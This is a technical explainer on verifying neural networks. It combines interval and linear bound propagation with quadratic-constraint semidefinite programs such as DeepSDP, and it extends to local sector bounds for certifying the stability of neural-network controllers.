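# Tightening quadratic-constraint analysis of neural networks with local sector bounds from interval propagation

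## Neuron ranges, sectors and semidefinite certificates

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, such as all slight alterations of one photograph or every position an aircraft might occupy. Such sets can be infinite, so testing individual inputs can't cover them. One kind of proof replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with quadratic inequalities and then solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices. It tends to give tight answers but requires a lot of computation. Another kind carries intervals, or pairs of linear bounds, through the network from input to output, which is much faster but often gives loose answers. The two work well together because the faster method can first find the range of values each neuron can take, and the semidefinite program can then use sharper inequalities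 that need to hold only over those ranges.

### The network and the question

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Write y⁰ = x for the input. Layer k first forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs,

vᵏ = Wᵏyᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ,

where the matrix Wᵏ holds the weights and the vector bᵏ the biases. It then applies one fixed activation function φ to each entry, yᵏ = φ(vᵏ). The number v that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation, and the number y that leaves is its post-activation. After the last hidden layer one more affine map produces the output f(x). Two common activation functions are ReLU, φ(v) = max(v, 0), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1.

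The verification problem is to decide whether c·f(x) ≤ d for every x in X, given a set X of inputs, a vector c and a number d. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, give the example of an image classifier. X contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε, and the inequality means that a particular wrong class never outscores the right one. When the network controls a physical system, f(x) is the control command and the inequality might limit its size.

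Exact methods for this question exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a guaranteed upper bound on c·f(x) over X and compare it with d. If the bound is at most d, the property holds. If it is larger, the result is inconclusive, because the property may still hold and the bound may be loose. The looseness of the bound therefore determines which true properties can be proved.

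### Quadratic constraints and sectors

A quadratic constraint (QC) is a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of an activation function satisfies. In matrix form it reads

zᵀQz ≥ 0 with z = (v, φ(v), 1), for every v,

where Q is a symmetric matrix. The trick is to throw the function away and keep the inequality. Anything provable about all pairs (v, y) that satisfy the inequality is true of the pairs that the real neuron produces, since those are among them.

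The most useful QC is the sector. A function lies in the sector [α, β] if

(y − αv)(y − βv) ≤ 0

for every pair, which means that y always sits between the lines αv and βv. (The lines may also pass through another reference point, such as the equilibrium of a controlled system.) ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector [0, 1], where the condition becomes y(y − v) ≤ 0. ReLU runs along the edge of this sector, so for ReLU the condition holds with equality, and adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v recovers the function exactly. Tanh runs through the interior, and the sector is a much cruder description of it.

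A tighter description is possible once we have the neuron's range, a proven interval [l, u] that contains v for every input in X. If the range contains zero, Fazlyab and colleagues raise the lower slope of tanh from 0 to the smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u. This gives the sector [0.33, 1] for the range [−3, 3] and [0.76, 1] for [−1, 1]. If the range lies to one side of zero, the upper slope can also be lowered. On [1, 3], for example, tanh lies in the sector [0.33, 0.76]. These local sectors can be narrower than any sector that holds everywhere because they are allowed to fail for values of v outside the range.

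### From constraints to a semidefinite program

Suppose a single neuron y = φ(x) receives an input x in [−1, 1], and all that is known about φ is that it lies in the sector [0, 1]. The claim is that y ≤ 1. Two facts are available, 1 − x² ≥ 0 from the input set and y(x − y) ≥ 0 from the sector. The following identity, which a reader can check by expanding it, settles the matter:

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + 1·y(x − y) + ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

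The first two terms on the right come from the known facts, with weights ½ and 1, and the last two are squares. All four are nonnegative, so 1 − y is too.

This is the S-procedure, a standard tool of control theory. To deduce g₀ ≥ 0 from g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0, we look for nonnegative multipliers τ₁, …, τₘ such that g₀ − τ₁g₁ − … − τₘgₘ is nonnegative for all values of the variables. If a constraint is an equation, its multiplier may have either sign. A 2021 tutorial by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, points out that with a single constraint the search succeeds whenever the implication is true. With several constraints it can fail even when the implication is true.

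The proof above uses only the sector condition on φ, so it gives the same bound of 1 for every function that satisfies that condition. The bound is exact for ReLU, which reaches 1 at x = 1, but loose for tanh, whose true maximum is about 0.76.

Finding the multipliers by hand is hopeless for a real network, but a computer can search for them. Replace the claimed bound 1 with an unknown d, and call the two multipliers τ and λ. The leftover polynomial d − y − τ(1 − x²) − λy(x − y) equals zᵀMz with z = (x, y, 1), where the matrix M has the rows

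(τ, −λ/2, 0)
(−λ/2, λ, −1/2)
(0, −1/2, d − τ).

The polynomial is nonnegative everywhere exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Every entry of M is linear in τ, λ and d, so this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimizing d subject to an LMI is a semidefinite program (SDP). Here the solution is d = 1, with the weights used above, τ = ½ and λ = 1.

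The analysis of a full network works the same way but uses a bigger matrix, with one row for each input coordinate, one for each neuron in every hidden layer and one for the constant. A single weighted sum combines the constraints on the input set, the constraints on all the activation functions and the property to be proved. DeepSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, is an SDP of this form.

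With n neurons, that matrix has about n² entries, and a general-purpose interior-point solver has to solve linear systems with roughly that many unknowns at every step. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, estimate that this takes order n⁶ time and n⁴ memory, so doubling the network multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. Their own solver instead uses a less precise first-order method whose memory use grows only in proportion to n. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, give a lower growth rate, about n³, for more recent formulations and solvers. Even in small experiments, DeepSDP's average running time on randomly generated networks rose from 0.8 seconds with one hidden layer to 165 seconds with five.

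Better solvers let SDP methods handle larger networks, but network size still limits them. As of November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe SDP methods as computationally impractical above about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation reaches networks with millions. They add that in deep networks an SDP is effective only if it starts from tight ranges for the intermediate neurons, and that finding all those ranges with the SDP itself would require far too much computation. It therefore makes sense to compute the ranges with bound propagation and use them in the SDP.

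### Computing neuron ranges

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get ranges. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write it in centre-radius form. Suppose each post-activation yⱼ of the previous layer lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ. Then the pre-activation v = w·y + b of a neuron in the next layer lies in the interval

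w·c + b ± Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ.

Each term wⱼyⱼ differs from wⱼcⱼ by at most |wⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case all the differences have the same sign. Because ReLU and tanh never decrease, IBP turns a range [l, u] for v into the range [φ(l), φ(u)] for y, which is the input range for the next layer. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for training networks with provable robustness are based on IBP.

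In a ReLU network, a neuron's pre-activation range determines whether it is active, inactive or unstable. For example, if the single input x lies in [−1, 1] (centre 0, radius 1), neurons with pre-activations x + 2, x − 2 and x are active, inactive and unstable, respectively.

| Pre-activation | Range | Kind | Post-activation on this range | Local sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | [1, 3] | active | y₁ = x + 2 | [1, 1] |
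| x − 2 | [−3, −1] | inactive | y₂ = 0 | [0, 0] |
| x | [−1, 1] | unstable | y₃ = max(x, 0) | [0, 1] |

On this input set, the active neuron is linear and the inactive neuron always outputs zero. A verifier only has to approximate the unstable neuron, because it is the only one that remains nonlinear.

Now let the network's output be y₁ − y₃ = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x). IBP gives y₁ in [1, 3] and y₃ in [0, 1]. The output interval therefore has centre 2 − ½ and radius 1 + ½, which makes it [0, 3]. The true range is [1, 2], since the output equals x + 2 for negative x and stays at 2 from zero onwards, so IBP is off by 1 at both ends. An output of 3 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x ≤ 0 in the second, and an output of 0 would require x = −1 in the first and x = 1 in the second. Both neuron intervals are exact, and the error comes entirely from subtracting them in a way that does not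 account for the neurons receiving the same x.

This "dependency problem" is as old as interval arithmetic, and it worsens through successive layers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) shows it in a neural decoder for images sent by radio. Imperfect reception rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle, but separate intervals for the symbols treat that rotation as many independent errors. When Le and colleagues described the rotation by two shared coordinates, the median certified bound on the reconstruction error of their largest decoder fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

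Linear bound propagation deals with part of the problem by carrying expressions in x instead of bare numbers, a remedy that *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes for verifiers in general. It encloses each unstable ReLU with range [l, u] between two lines. The upper line is the chord through (l, 0) and (u, u),

y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line is y ≥ av for any slope a between 0 and 1. The method then works backwards from the quantity to be bounded. It replaces each post-activation with its upper or lower line, whichever is safe given the sign of its coefficient, substitutes the affine map behind it, and repeats until only x remains. Maximizing or minimizing a linear expression over a box is then the centre-radius step again.

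In the example, y₁ = x + 2 needs no approximation, and the chord for y₃ is (x + 1)/2. For the lower end of the output,

y₁ − y₃ ≥ x + 2 − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 3)/2 ≥ 1.

For the upper end, y₃ enters with a minus sign, so its lower line is the one that counts:

y₁ − y₃ ≤ x + 2 − ax = 2 + (1 − a)x ≤ 3 − a.

With a = 0 this is no better than IBP, but with a = 1 it gives an upper bound of 2, and the range [1, 2] is exact. CROWN, a widely used form of linear propagation, picks slope 1 when u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise, as stated in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020). For the range [−1, 1] it therefore picks a = 1, which is the right choice in this example.

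CROWN's choice of slope is not always the best one. If the output is instead ½y₁ − y₃ − 1, which equals x/2 − max(x, 0) on this input set, the true range is [−½, 0]. CROWN's slope of 1 gives an upper bound of ½, while a slope of ½ gives the exact bound of 0. α-CROWN therefore improves the slopes by gradient descent, which takes many passes through the network. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that α-CROWN underlies the top two verifiers in each of the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

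In their description of a CROWN run, IBP first identifies the unstable neurons, backward passes then tighten the ranges of the intermediate layers, and a last pass bounds the output. Each tightening shows that some neurons are stable and gives the rest a smaller enclosure. The triangle between the chord and the ReLU graph has area ½|l|u, so its area is four times as large for a range of [−2, 2] as for [−1, 1].

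An SDP profits from ranges too, even though it already keeps track of the shared x. Give it the input constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 and, for y₁ and y₃ separately, only the facts about ReLU that hold everywhere: y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0. Its best upper bound on y₁ − y₃ is then 1 + √5/2, or about 2.12. That is much better than 3, but still not 2. Once IBP has supplied the range [1, 3] for the first neuron, the equation y₁ = x + 2 becomes available, and the proof fits on one line:

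2 − (y₁ − y₃) = (x + 2 − y₁) + (y₃ − x).

The first bracket is zero and the second is nonnegative. The global inequality y₁ ≥ x + 2 would not be enough here, because it would need a multiplier of −1, and only an equation permits a negative multiplier. DeepSDP systematically uses multipliers freed in this way. Constraints that couple the two neurons would also close this gap, but the number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the network's size.

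Many SDP verifiers also add the range of each post-activation as a separate constraint, (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0, but *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that this inherited practice can do harm. SDP solvers rely on the feasible set having an interior, which tends to disappear in deep ReLU networks. With 20 neurons per layer and 512-bit arithmetic, a solver completed their test for such an interior on 98% of handwritten-digit problems at eight layers, 18% at ten and none at sixteen. The upper limits in the range constraints were among the causes. The form in which a range enters the SDP therefore needs some thought, but ranges can still be used to sort neurons. Ueda and colleagues themselves use α-CROWN to help delete inactive neurons before they solve anything.

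### Where a local constraint is valid

The equation y₁ = x + 2 holds only for x ≥ −2. At x = −3, both neurons in the example output zero, so the network's output is 0, which is outside the certified range [1, 2]. The certificate is still correct because it covers only inputs in [−1, 1].

For a network in isolation this condition is easy to meet. The user fixes X at the outset. IBP or linear propagation proves the first layer's ranges from X, the second layer's from the first, and so on, so every range holds for every x in X, and so does every local constraint built on it. A range wider than necessary does no damage beyond a weaker result. A range that is too narrow ruins the proof, which is why recording the extremes over a few thousand sampled inputs is no substitute for propagation. (Rounding is a smaller worry of the same kind: LeCates and Wu point out that leading tools compute in ordinary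 floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.)

A network that controls a physical system is harder to analyze because its output changes the system's state, which then becomes the network's next input. The neuron ranges are computed from an assumed set of states, and the sector inequalities alone don't guarantee that the state stays in that set. The proof must also establish this, usually by finding a smaller set inside the assumed one that the system never leaves.

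## DeepSDP: local constraints for ReLU networks

DeepSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, handles the simple case of a standalone network with a fixed input set X, so running IBP once before solving the semidefinite program gives all the ranges. The method accepts other activation functions, but all its experiments use ReLU.

### Constraints that hold everywhere

For a single neuron with pre-activation v and post-activation y, DeepSDP starts from the three facts that define ReLU:

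y(y − v) = 0, y ≥ 0, y ≥ v.

Multiplying each fact by a weight and adding gives one quadratic constraint,

−λy(y − v) + ν(y − v) + ηy ≥ 0.

Here λ can have either sign, but ν and η have to be nonnegative.

Another family of constraints couples pairs of neurons. The chord between any two points of the ReLU graph has a slope between 0 and 1, so any two neurons i and j satisfy

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ − vᵢ + vⱼ) ≤ 0,

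which enters the proof with a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The two neurons may even sit in different layers, as long as both use the same activation function.

The previous section's example shows what a pair constraint can do. Let D = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x). The two pre-activations always differ by 2, so the pair constraint becomes D(2 − D) ≥ 0, and the identity

2 − D = ½D(2 − D) + ½(2 − D)²

proves D ≤ 2 without any neuron ranges. The single-neuron constraints alone stopped at 2.12, and IBP's range for the first neuron was the other way of closing that gap.

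Using ranges takes much less computation than coupling pairs of neurons. In a network with n neurons, coupling every pair raises the number of multipliers from order n to order n². Fazlyab and colleagues saw no loss when they dropped pairs within a layer, but pairs across layers were sometimes very effective. In small random networks with ten neurons per layer, the pair constraints visibly shrank the polygon that DeepSDP drew around the set of possible outputs, especially when the networks were deep. Most pairs were redundant, but the paper gives no way to tell in advance which ones matter.

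### What a neuron range changes

Once IBP has sorted the neurons into active, inactive and unstable ones, the stable neurons get stronger constraints.

| State | Sector | Sector equation (λ of either sign) | y ≥ v | y ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | [1, 1] | (y − v)² = 0 | becomes y = v, ν of either sign | stays, η ≥ 0 |
| inactive | [0, 0] | y² = 0 | stays, ν ≥ 0 | becomes y = 0, η of either sign |
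| unstable | [0, 1] | y(y − v) = 0 | stays, ν ≥ 0 | stays, η ≥ 0 |

The pair constraints also change. The chord between two active neurons has slope exactly 1, and the chord between two inactive neurons has slope exactly 0. In both cases the constraint holds with equality, so λᵢⱼ may be negative. For all other pairs it remains an inequality.

A single inactive neuron is enough to show the gain. Let v = x − 2 with x in [−1, 1]. The range is [−3, −1], so the neuron always outputs 0. The constraints that hold everywhere can't prove this. The best they can do is y ≤ 1/8, by the identity

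1/8 − y = (1/8)(1 − x²) − ½y(y − x + 2) + ½(y − x/2)².

On the right-hand side, the first term is nonnegative on the input set, the second is zero for a real neuron, and the third is a square.

No other choice of multipliers gives a tighter bound. The semidefinite program is loose because, like semidefinite relaxations in general, it enforces the constraints only on average over mixtures of states. Consider a mixture of two states of the neuron, (x, y) = (1, ½) and (−1, −½), with weights 5/8 and 3/8. Neither state is possible for a ReLU, but the mixture satisfies every constraint on average: 1 − x² and y(y − v) average 0, y averages 1/8, and y − v averages 15/8. A certificate is a polynomial identity, so it still holds after averaging. Every term on its right-hand side then has a nonnegative average, so the certified bound must be at least 1/8, the average of y.

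With the range in hand, the proof is almost embarrassingly short. The fact y ≥ 0 has become y = 0, its multiplier η may be −1, and

0 − y = (−1)·y.

So y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0.

Errors of 1/8 add up across neurons. Suppose the next layer sums a hundred copies of this neuron. The same mixture, with all the copies equal, satisfies every global constraint on average, including the pair constraints. The certified upper bound on the sum is therefore 12.5, even though the sum is always zero.

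### Why the bound can't get worse

Adding a valid constraint to the program never loosens the bound. Any earlier certificate still works with the new multiplier set to zero, so the program minimizes over a larger set of certificates. The same is true of allowing a multiplier to be negative when it previously had to be nonnegative.

There is one wrinkle. For stable neurons the table replaces the equation y(y − v) = 0 with a square, so an old certificate might rely on a term that is no longer there. In fact nothing is lost. Write e = y − v for an active neuron, and let q be any other linear expression in the variables. For every ε > 0,

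eq ≥ −εq² − e²/(4ε),

because the difference between the two sides is a square. The term in e² is available with any multiplier, since e² = 0. The term in q² costs as little as one likes, because the variables are bounded and ε can be tiny. A free multiplier on (y − v)² therefore does the work of every product of y − v with something else, up to an arbitrarily small error. In effect it substitutes v for y throughout the problem. For an inactive neuron, y² = 0 similarly substitutes 0 for y.

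So the freed pair multipliers are redundant in principle once the squared equations are present. In practice, a small ε means a huge multiplier, which is hard for a numerical solver to handle. The squared equations also leave the set of averages described above without an interior, which is the difficulty that Ueda and colleagues found in deep networks. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) use the same information more cleanly by removing the stable neurons before building the program.

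### The local matrix, and a misprint

To put these constraints into an SDP we need their matrix, and it is safer to derive it than to copy it. Let αᵢ and βᵢ be the ends of neuron i's sector in the table, so that its sector equation is (yᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(yᵢ − βᵢvᵢ) = 0. Stack all the pre-activations into v and all the post-activations into y. Adding the weighted constraints and doubling the result, to avoid fractions, gives zᵀQz ≥ 0 with z = (v, y, 1), where Q has the block rows

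(−2 diag(αᵢβᵢλᵢ), diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ) + T, −ν)
(diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ) + T, −2 diag(λᵢ) − 2T, ν + η)
(−νᵀ, νᵀ + ηᵀ, 0).

The matrix T collects the pair constraints. It is the sum of λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs, where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector.

In both preprint versions of the paper, Lemma 4, which states this matrix, has only −2T in the middle block and omits the term −2 diag(λᵢ). The printed matrix fails even for a single unstable neuron. Without the missing term, the neuron's sector equation contributes 2λvy, which has to be nonnegative. But it equals −2 when λ = −1, which is allowed, and v = y = 1, which is a possible state of the neuron. An implementation of the lemma as printed, with λ free, could therefore produce "certificates" for false statements.

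This looks like a slip in writing out the result, since the appendix starts from the correct constraints and the paper's matrix for the global case includes the term. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) also write −2T in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, but their T contains the λᵢ, so the formula is correct there.

Another difference from the derived matrix is that the printed lemma attaches the local slopes to ν and η as well. This is harmless, but it discards y ≥ v for inactive neurons and y ≥ 0 for active ones, which still hold and can be useful. For an inactive neuron, y ≥ v now amounts to v ≤ 0, which restricts the outputs of the previous layer.

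The revised preprint repaired a gap in the theory. The main theorems of the original version required the constraints to hold at every possible pre-activation, but local constraints do not. In the revision, Fazlyab and colleagues require them to hold only at pre-activations that some input in X can produce, a condition that IBP guarantees.

### Ranges of unstable neurons

For an unstable neuron, this local constraint uses the range only to establish that the neuron is unstable, so a neuron with range [−0.01, 5] gets the same constraints as one with range [−5, 5].

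Take v = x + ½ with x in [−1, 1], so that the range is [−½, 3/2]. The chord over this range gives y ≤ ¾v + 3/8, and therefore y − ¾v is at most 3/8. The best bound available from the constraints that hold everywhere is 7/16:

7/16 − (y − ¾v) = ¼(1 − x²) + y(v − y) + (y − v/2 − ½)².

In their 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues describe unstable neurons in a way that does use l and u. Let s = u(v − l)/(u − l) − y be the distance from y up to the chord. They keep the equation y(y − v) = 0 and add

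ys ≥ 0 and (y − v)s ≥ 0.

These constraints describe the ReLU graph over [l, u] exactly. They also imply the chord bound s ≥ 0. In the example,

s = ⅔ys + 2(y − v)s + (8/3)s²,

and since s equals 3/8 − (y − ¾v) here, the bound drops to the exact value. The tutorial recommends this description because it needs fewer constraints than the usual three facts plus a separate constraint for the range. It has no experiments, though, so it doesn't establish how much the chord terms tighten the bound for a whole network.

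### Building the full program

The program needs constraints on the input set as well as on the activations. For an input box with nₓ coordinates, nₓ constraints are enough, one of the form (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 per coordinate. Multiplying the box's inequalities in other combinations brings the total to about 2nₓ² valid constraints, but Fazlyab and colleagues found that the extra ones did not tighten the result.

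Each run of the program bounds the output in one direction c, so enclosing the set of possible outputs in a polygon takes one run per side. A variant finds a small enclosing ellipsoid instead.

Without pair constraints across layers, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the big matrix are zero. Chordal-DeepSDP, a later reformulation implemented in the *nn sdp* repository, exploits this sparsity. Pair constraints between neurons in distant layers help most in deep networks, but they fill in the empty blocks and so reduce the sparsity that makes such networks feasible to analyse.

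### Bounds on random networks

The main comparison uses random networks with 10 inputs, one output and between one and five hidden layers. For each depth, Fazlyab and colleagues drew 100 networks with normally distributed weights and biases. The input set was the box of radius 0.2 around the point with every coordinate equal to 1, and the task was to bound the output from above. They compared DeepSDP with three other methods:

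- mixed-integer programming, which finds the true maximum
- an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, which returns in the section on image classifiers
- a linear programming relaxation

The table gives each method's average upper bound, where lower is better. It also gives, in brackets, the average time on a five-core personal computer with 8 GB of memory for every method except the linear program.

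| Hidden layers | Exact method (true maximum) | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04 s) | 1.12 (0.82 s) | 1.13 (0.55 s) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (25.96 s) | 2.52 (8.26 s) | 2.74 (4.71 s) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34.18 s) | 12.21 (31.20 s) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (78.95 s) | 54.15 (94.74 s) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (164.63 s) | 266.3 (207.77 s) | 3004.9 |

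The linear program took negligible time, but its bound gets worse quickly with depth, from 1.6 times DeepSDP's bound at one layer to almost 14 times at five. DeepSDP improves less on the earlier semidefinite method, whose bound is practically the same at one layer and 22% higher at five. DeepSDP is also faster than that method from four layers on.

For networks like these with a single hidden layer, there is little reason to use any of the relaxations, because the exact method took 0.04 seconds. At two layers it needed 26 seconds, about three times as long as DeepSDP, and the table has no exact values for deeper networks. DeepSDP's average bound was 5% above the true maximum at one layer and 24% above it at two. Without an exact value at five layers, we can't tell how much of the 218.8 bound is looseness. The networks were untrained, and trained networks may behave differently.

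DeepSDP's average bound is above the true maximum wherever the true maximum is available, as it must be if the bounds are valid. This gives no sign that the experiments used the misprinted matrix, although averages can't rule out an invalid bound on an individual network.

### How much did the ranges contribute?

The experiments don't answer this, because all of them ran IBP first and the paper doesn't include a run of DeepSDP with only the constraints that hold everywhere. The other methods can't serve as that comparison because they differ from DeepSDP in more than their use of ranges, and the linear relaxation also needs ranges to draw its chords.

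A rough calculation from the stated distributions suggests that IBP should have found more than 60% of the first hidden layer's neurons to be stable, so the ranges could have helped there. Let σ be the standard deviation of the weights and biases. The centre of a first-layer neuron's range is its pre-activation at the all-ones point. This is the sum of ten weights and a bias, so its standard deviation is about 3.3σ. The radius is 0.2 times the sum of ten absolute weights, or about 1.6σ. A neuron is unstable when its centre is within one radius of zero, which happens about 37% of the time.

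Deeper layers probably have far fewer stable neurons. The centre of a neuron's range is again a sum of terms with random signs, so it grows only with the square root of the layer's width, while the radius is a sum of positive terms and grows in proportion to the width. By the same arithmetic, only about 1% of the second layer's neurons would be stable with 100 neurons per layer, the width in one of the paper's other experiments. In wide random networks, the freed multipliers would therefore have helped little beyond the first layer. Linear bound propagation or a smaller input box would probably have given the semidefinite program more neurons known to be stable.

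### Certifying a predictive controller

Fazlyab and colleagues also applied DeepSDP to a network that controls a physical system. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which at every step solves an optimization problem over the next several steps and applies only the first command of the solution. Evaluating a trained network takes much less computation than solving that problem each time, but the original controller's guarantees don't carry over to the network.

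The system has two state variables and one command u:

x₁⁺ = 1.2(x₁ + x₂) + u
x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u,

where the plus sign marks the value at the next step. Left alone, it is unstable. Both states have to stay within [−5, 5] and the command within [−1, 1]. The network has two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 neurons, and learned from the predictive controller's commands at 6,284 random states.

Nothing in the training forces the network's output f to respect the command limits, so the output has to be clipped. Clipping can itself be written with two more ReLU neurons:

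p = max(f + 1, 0), q = max(2 − p, 0), u = 1 − q.

If f lies between −1 and 1, then u = f; otherwise, u equals the nearer limit. The clipped controller is therefore a ReLU network with two extra layers, so DeepSDP can analyse it without new theory.

The aim is to find an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. The candidates are boxes in which both state variables lie within [−h, h]. For a given h, DeepSDP bounds the next state in several directions, enclosing all possible next states in a polygon. If the polygon lies inside the box, the box is invariant. The largest box that passed this test had h = 0.65.

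That is far smaller than the permitted half-width of 5, mostly because the set is a box rather than because the method is loose. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = h, the next value of x₁ is 2.4h + u. To stay in the box, this must be at most h, which requires u ≤ −1.4h. Since u can't go below −1, no controller can keep the system in a box with h above 5/7, or about 0.71. DeepSDP certified 91% of that limit, and the remaining gap includes the effect of any imperfections in the trained network. A set of a different shape might cover many more states.

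Invariance also keeps the local constraints valid in the feedback loop, because IBP computed the neuron ranges for states in the box and the system never leaves it. The certificate doesn't prove that the state ever settles at the equilibrium, since it could keep moving inside an invariant box forever.

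## Neural network controllers: local sectors and the region of attraction

A system that starts in an invariant set stays in it, but a controller usually also has to bring the system back to an equilibrium, a state in which it would remain. The starting states from which this happens make up the region of attraction, and the aim is to certify as much of this region as possible. Neuron ranges matter even more here than for an isolated network, because without them it is often impossible to certify any of the region.

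### A system with one state

One example is the closed loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.6 tanh(x). Without the controller, the plant (the system under control) multiplies its state by 1.2 at every step. A controller with a single tanh neuron adds the command −0.6 tanh(x).

Suppose all we know about tanh is that it lies in the sector [0, 1]. Then tanh(x) = sx for some s between 0 and 1, and

x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.6s)x.

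If s = 0, the state grows by 20% per step. So the global sector certifies nothing, not even for tiny x.

If x is restricted to [−r, r], s is at least tanh(r)/r, so each step multiplies the magnitude of the state by at most 1.2 − 0.6 tanh(r)/r. This factor is below 1 when tanh(r)/r > 1/3, which holds for r up to about 2.98. A state that starts in [−r, r] then moves closer to zero at every step, so it stays in the range and converges to zero. It shrinks by at least about 26% per step for r = 1 and about 9% for r = 2.

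In this example, the local sector adds no conservatism. At x ≈ 2.98, tanh(x)/x = 1/3, so x⁺ = x and the system has a second equilibrium. Trajectories that start beyond that point diverge.

The global sector fails for a reason that has little to do with this particular system. A certificate built from sectors covers every behaviour that satisfies them. With a lower slope of 0, this includes neurons whose outputs stay at their equilibrium values however far the inputs move. The command is then constant, so the plant runs without feedback. If the plant is unstable, no certificate that relies on the sector [0, 1] can exist. This rules out many interesting cases, since stabilizing an unstable plant is a common reason for using feedback.

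### From neuron ranges to a certified region

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extend the argument to plants with several states and networks with several layers. The plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu, and the network computes the command u from the state x. Write x* for the equilibrium, v* and y* for a neuron's pre-activation and post-activation there, and Δ for a deviation from equilibrium, so that Δx = x − x*. Their main theorem amounts to this procedure:

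1. Choose a half-width δ and give each first-layer neuron the range [v* − δ, v* + δ].
2. Run IBP from these ranges through the remaining layers.
3. For each neuron i, compute a sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] around its equilibrium point that holds over its range.
4. Look for a positive definite matrix P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that, with V(x) = ΔxᵀPΔx,

 V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δyᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δyᵢ) < 0

 for every nonzero combination of Δx and Δy.
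5. At the same time, require every state in the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 to keep the first-layer neurons inside the ranges chosen at the start.

If steps 4 and 5 succeed, the whole ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction.

V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory. Each sector term is nonnegative for a real neuron within its range, so the inequality in step 4 implies V(x⁺) < V(x). The deviations Δv, Δu and Δx⁺ are all linear in Δx and Δy, so the left-hand side is a quadratic form and step 4 is an LMI with one row for each state variable and each neuron.

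Step 5 is also an LMI. Let the row vector Wᵢ hold the weights of the i-th first-layer neuron. The largest value of WᵢΔx over the ellipsoid is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, so the requirement is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ². This holds exactly when the matrix with rows (δ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P) is positive semidefinite.

Both conditions go into one semidefinite program. To get a large ellipsoid, Yin and colleagues minimize the trace of P, which is the sum of 1/a² over the ellipsoid's semi-axes a. Maximizing the volume would mean minimizing log det P, which isn't convex in P.

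### Why the argument isn't circular

The sectors hold only while the state stays in the ellipsoid, and the proof that it stays there uses the sectors. The argument is not circular because it uses the sectors at one time step to show that the state is in the ellipsoid at the next.

Suppose the state is in the ellipsoid at step k. The first-layer pre-activations are then in their chosen ranges by step 5 of the procedure, and all the others are in their ranges by IBP, so every sector holds at step k. The LMI then gives V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) ≤ 1, so the state is still in the ellipsoid at step k + 1. The argument is not circular, because it uses only the sectors at step k to show this. By induction, the state never leaves the ellipsoid. Since the LMI is strict, V falls by at least a fixed multiple of |Δx|² at each step, so the state converges to x*.

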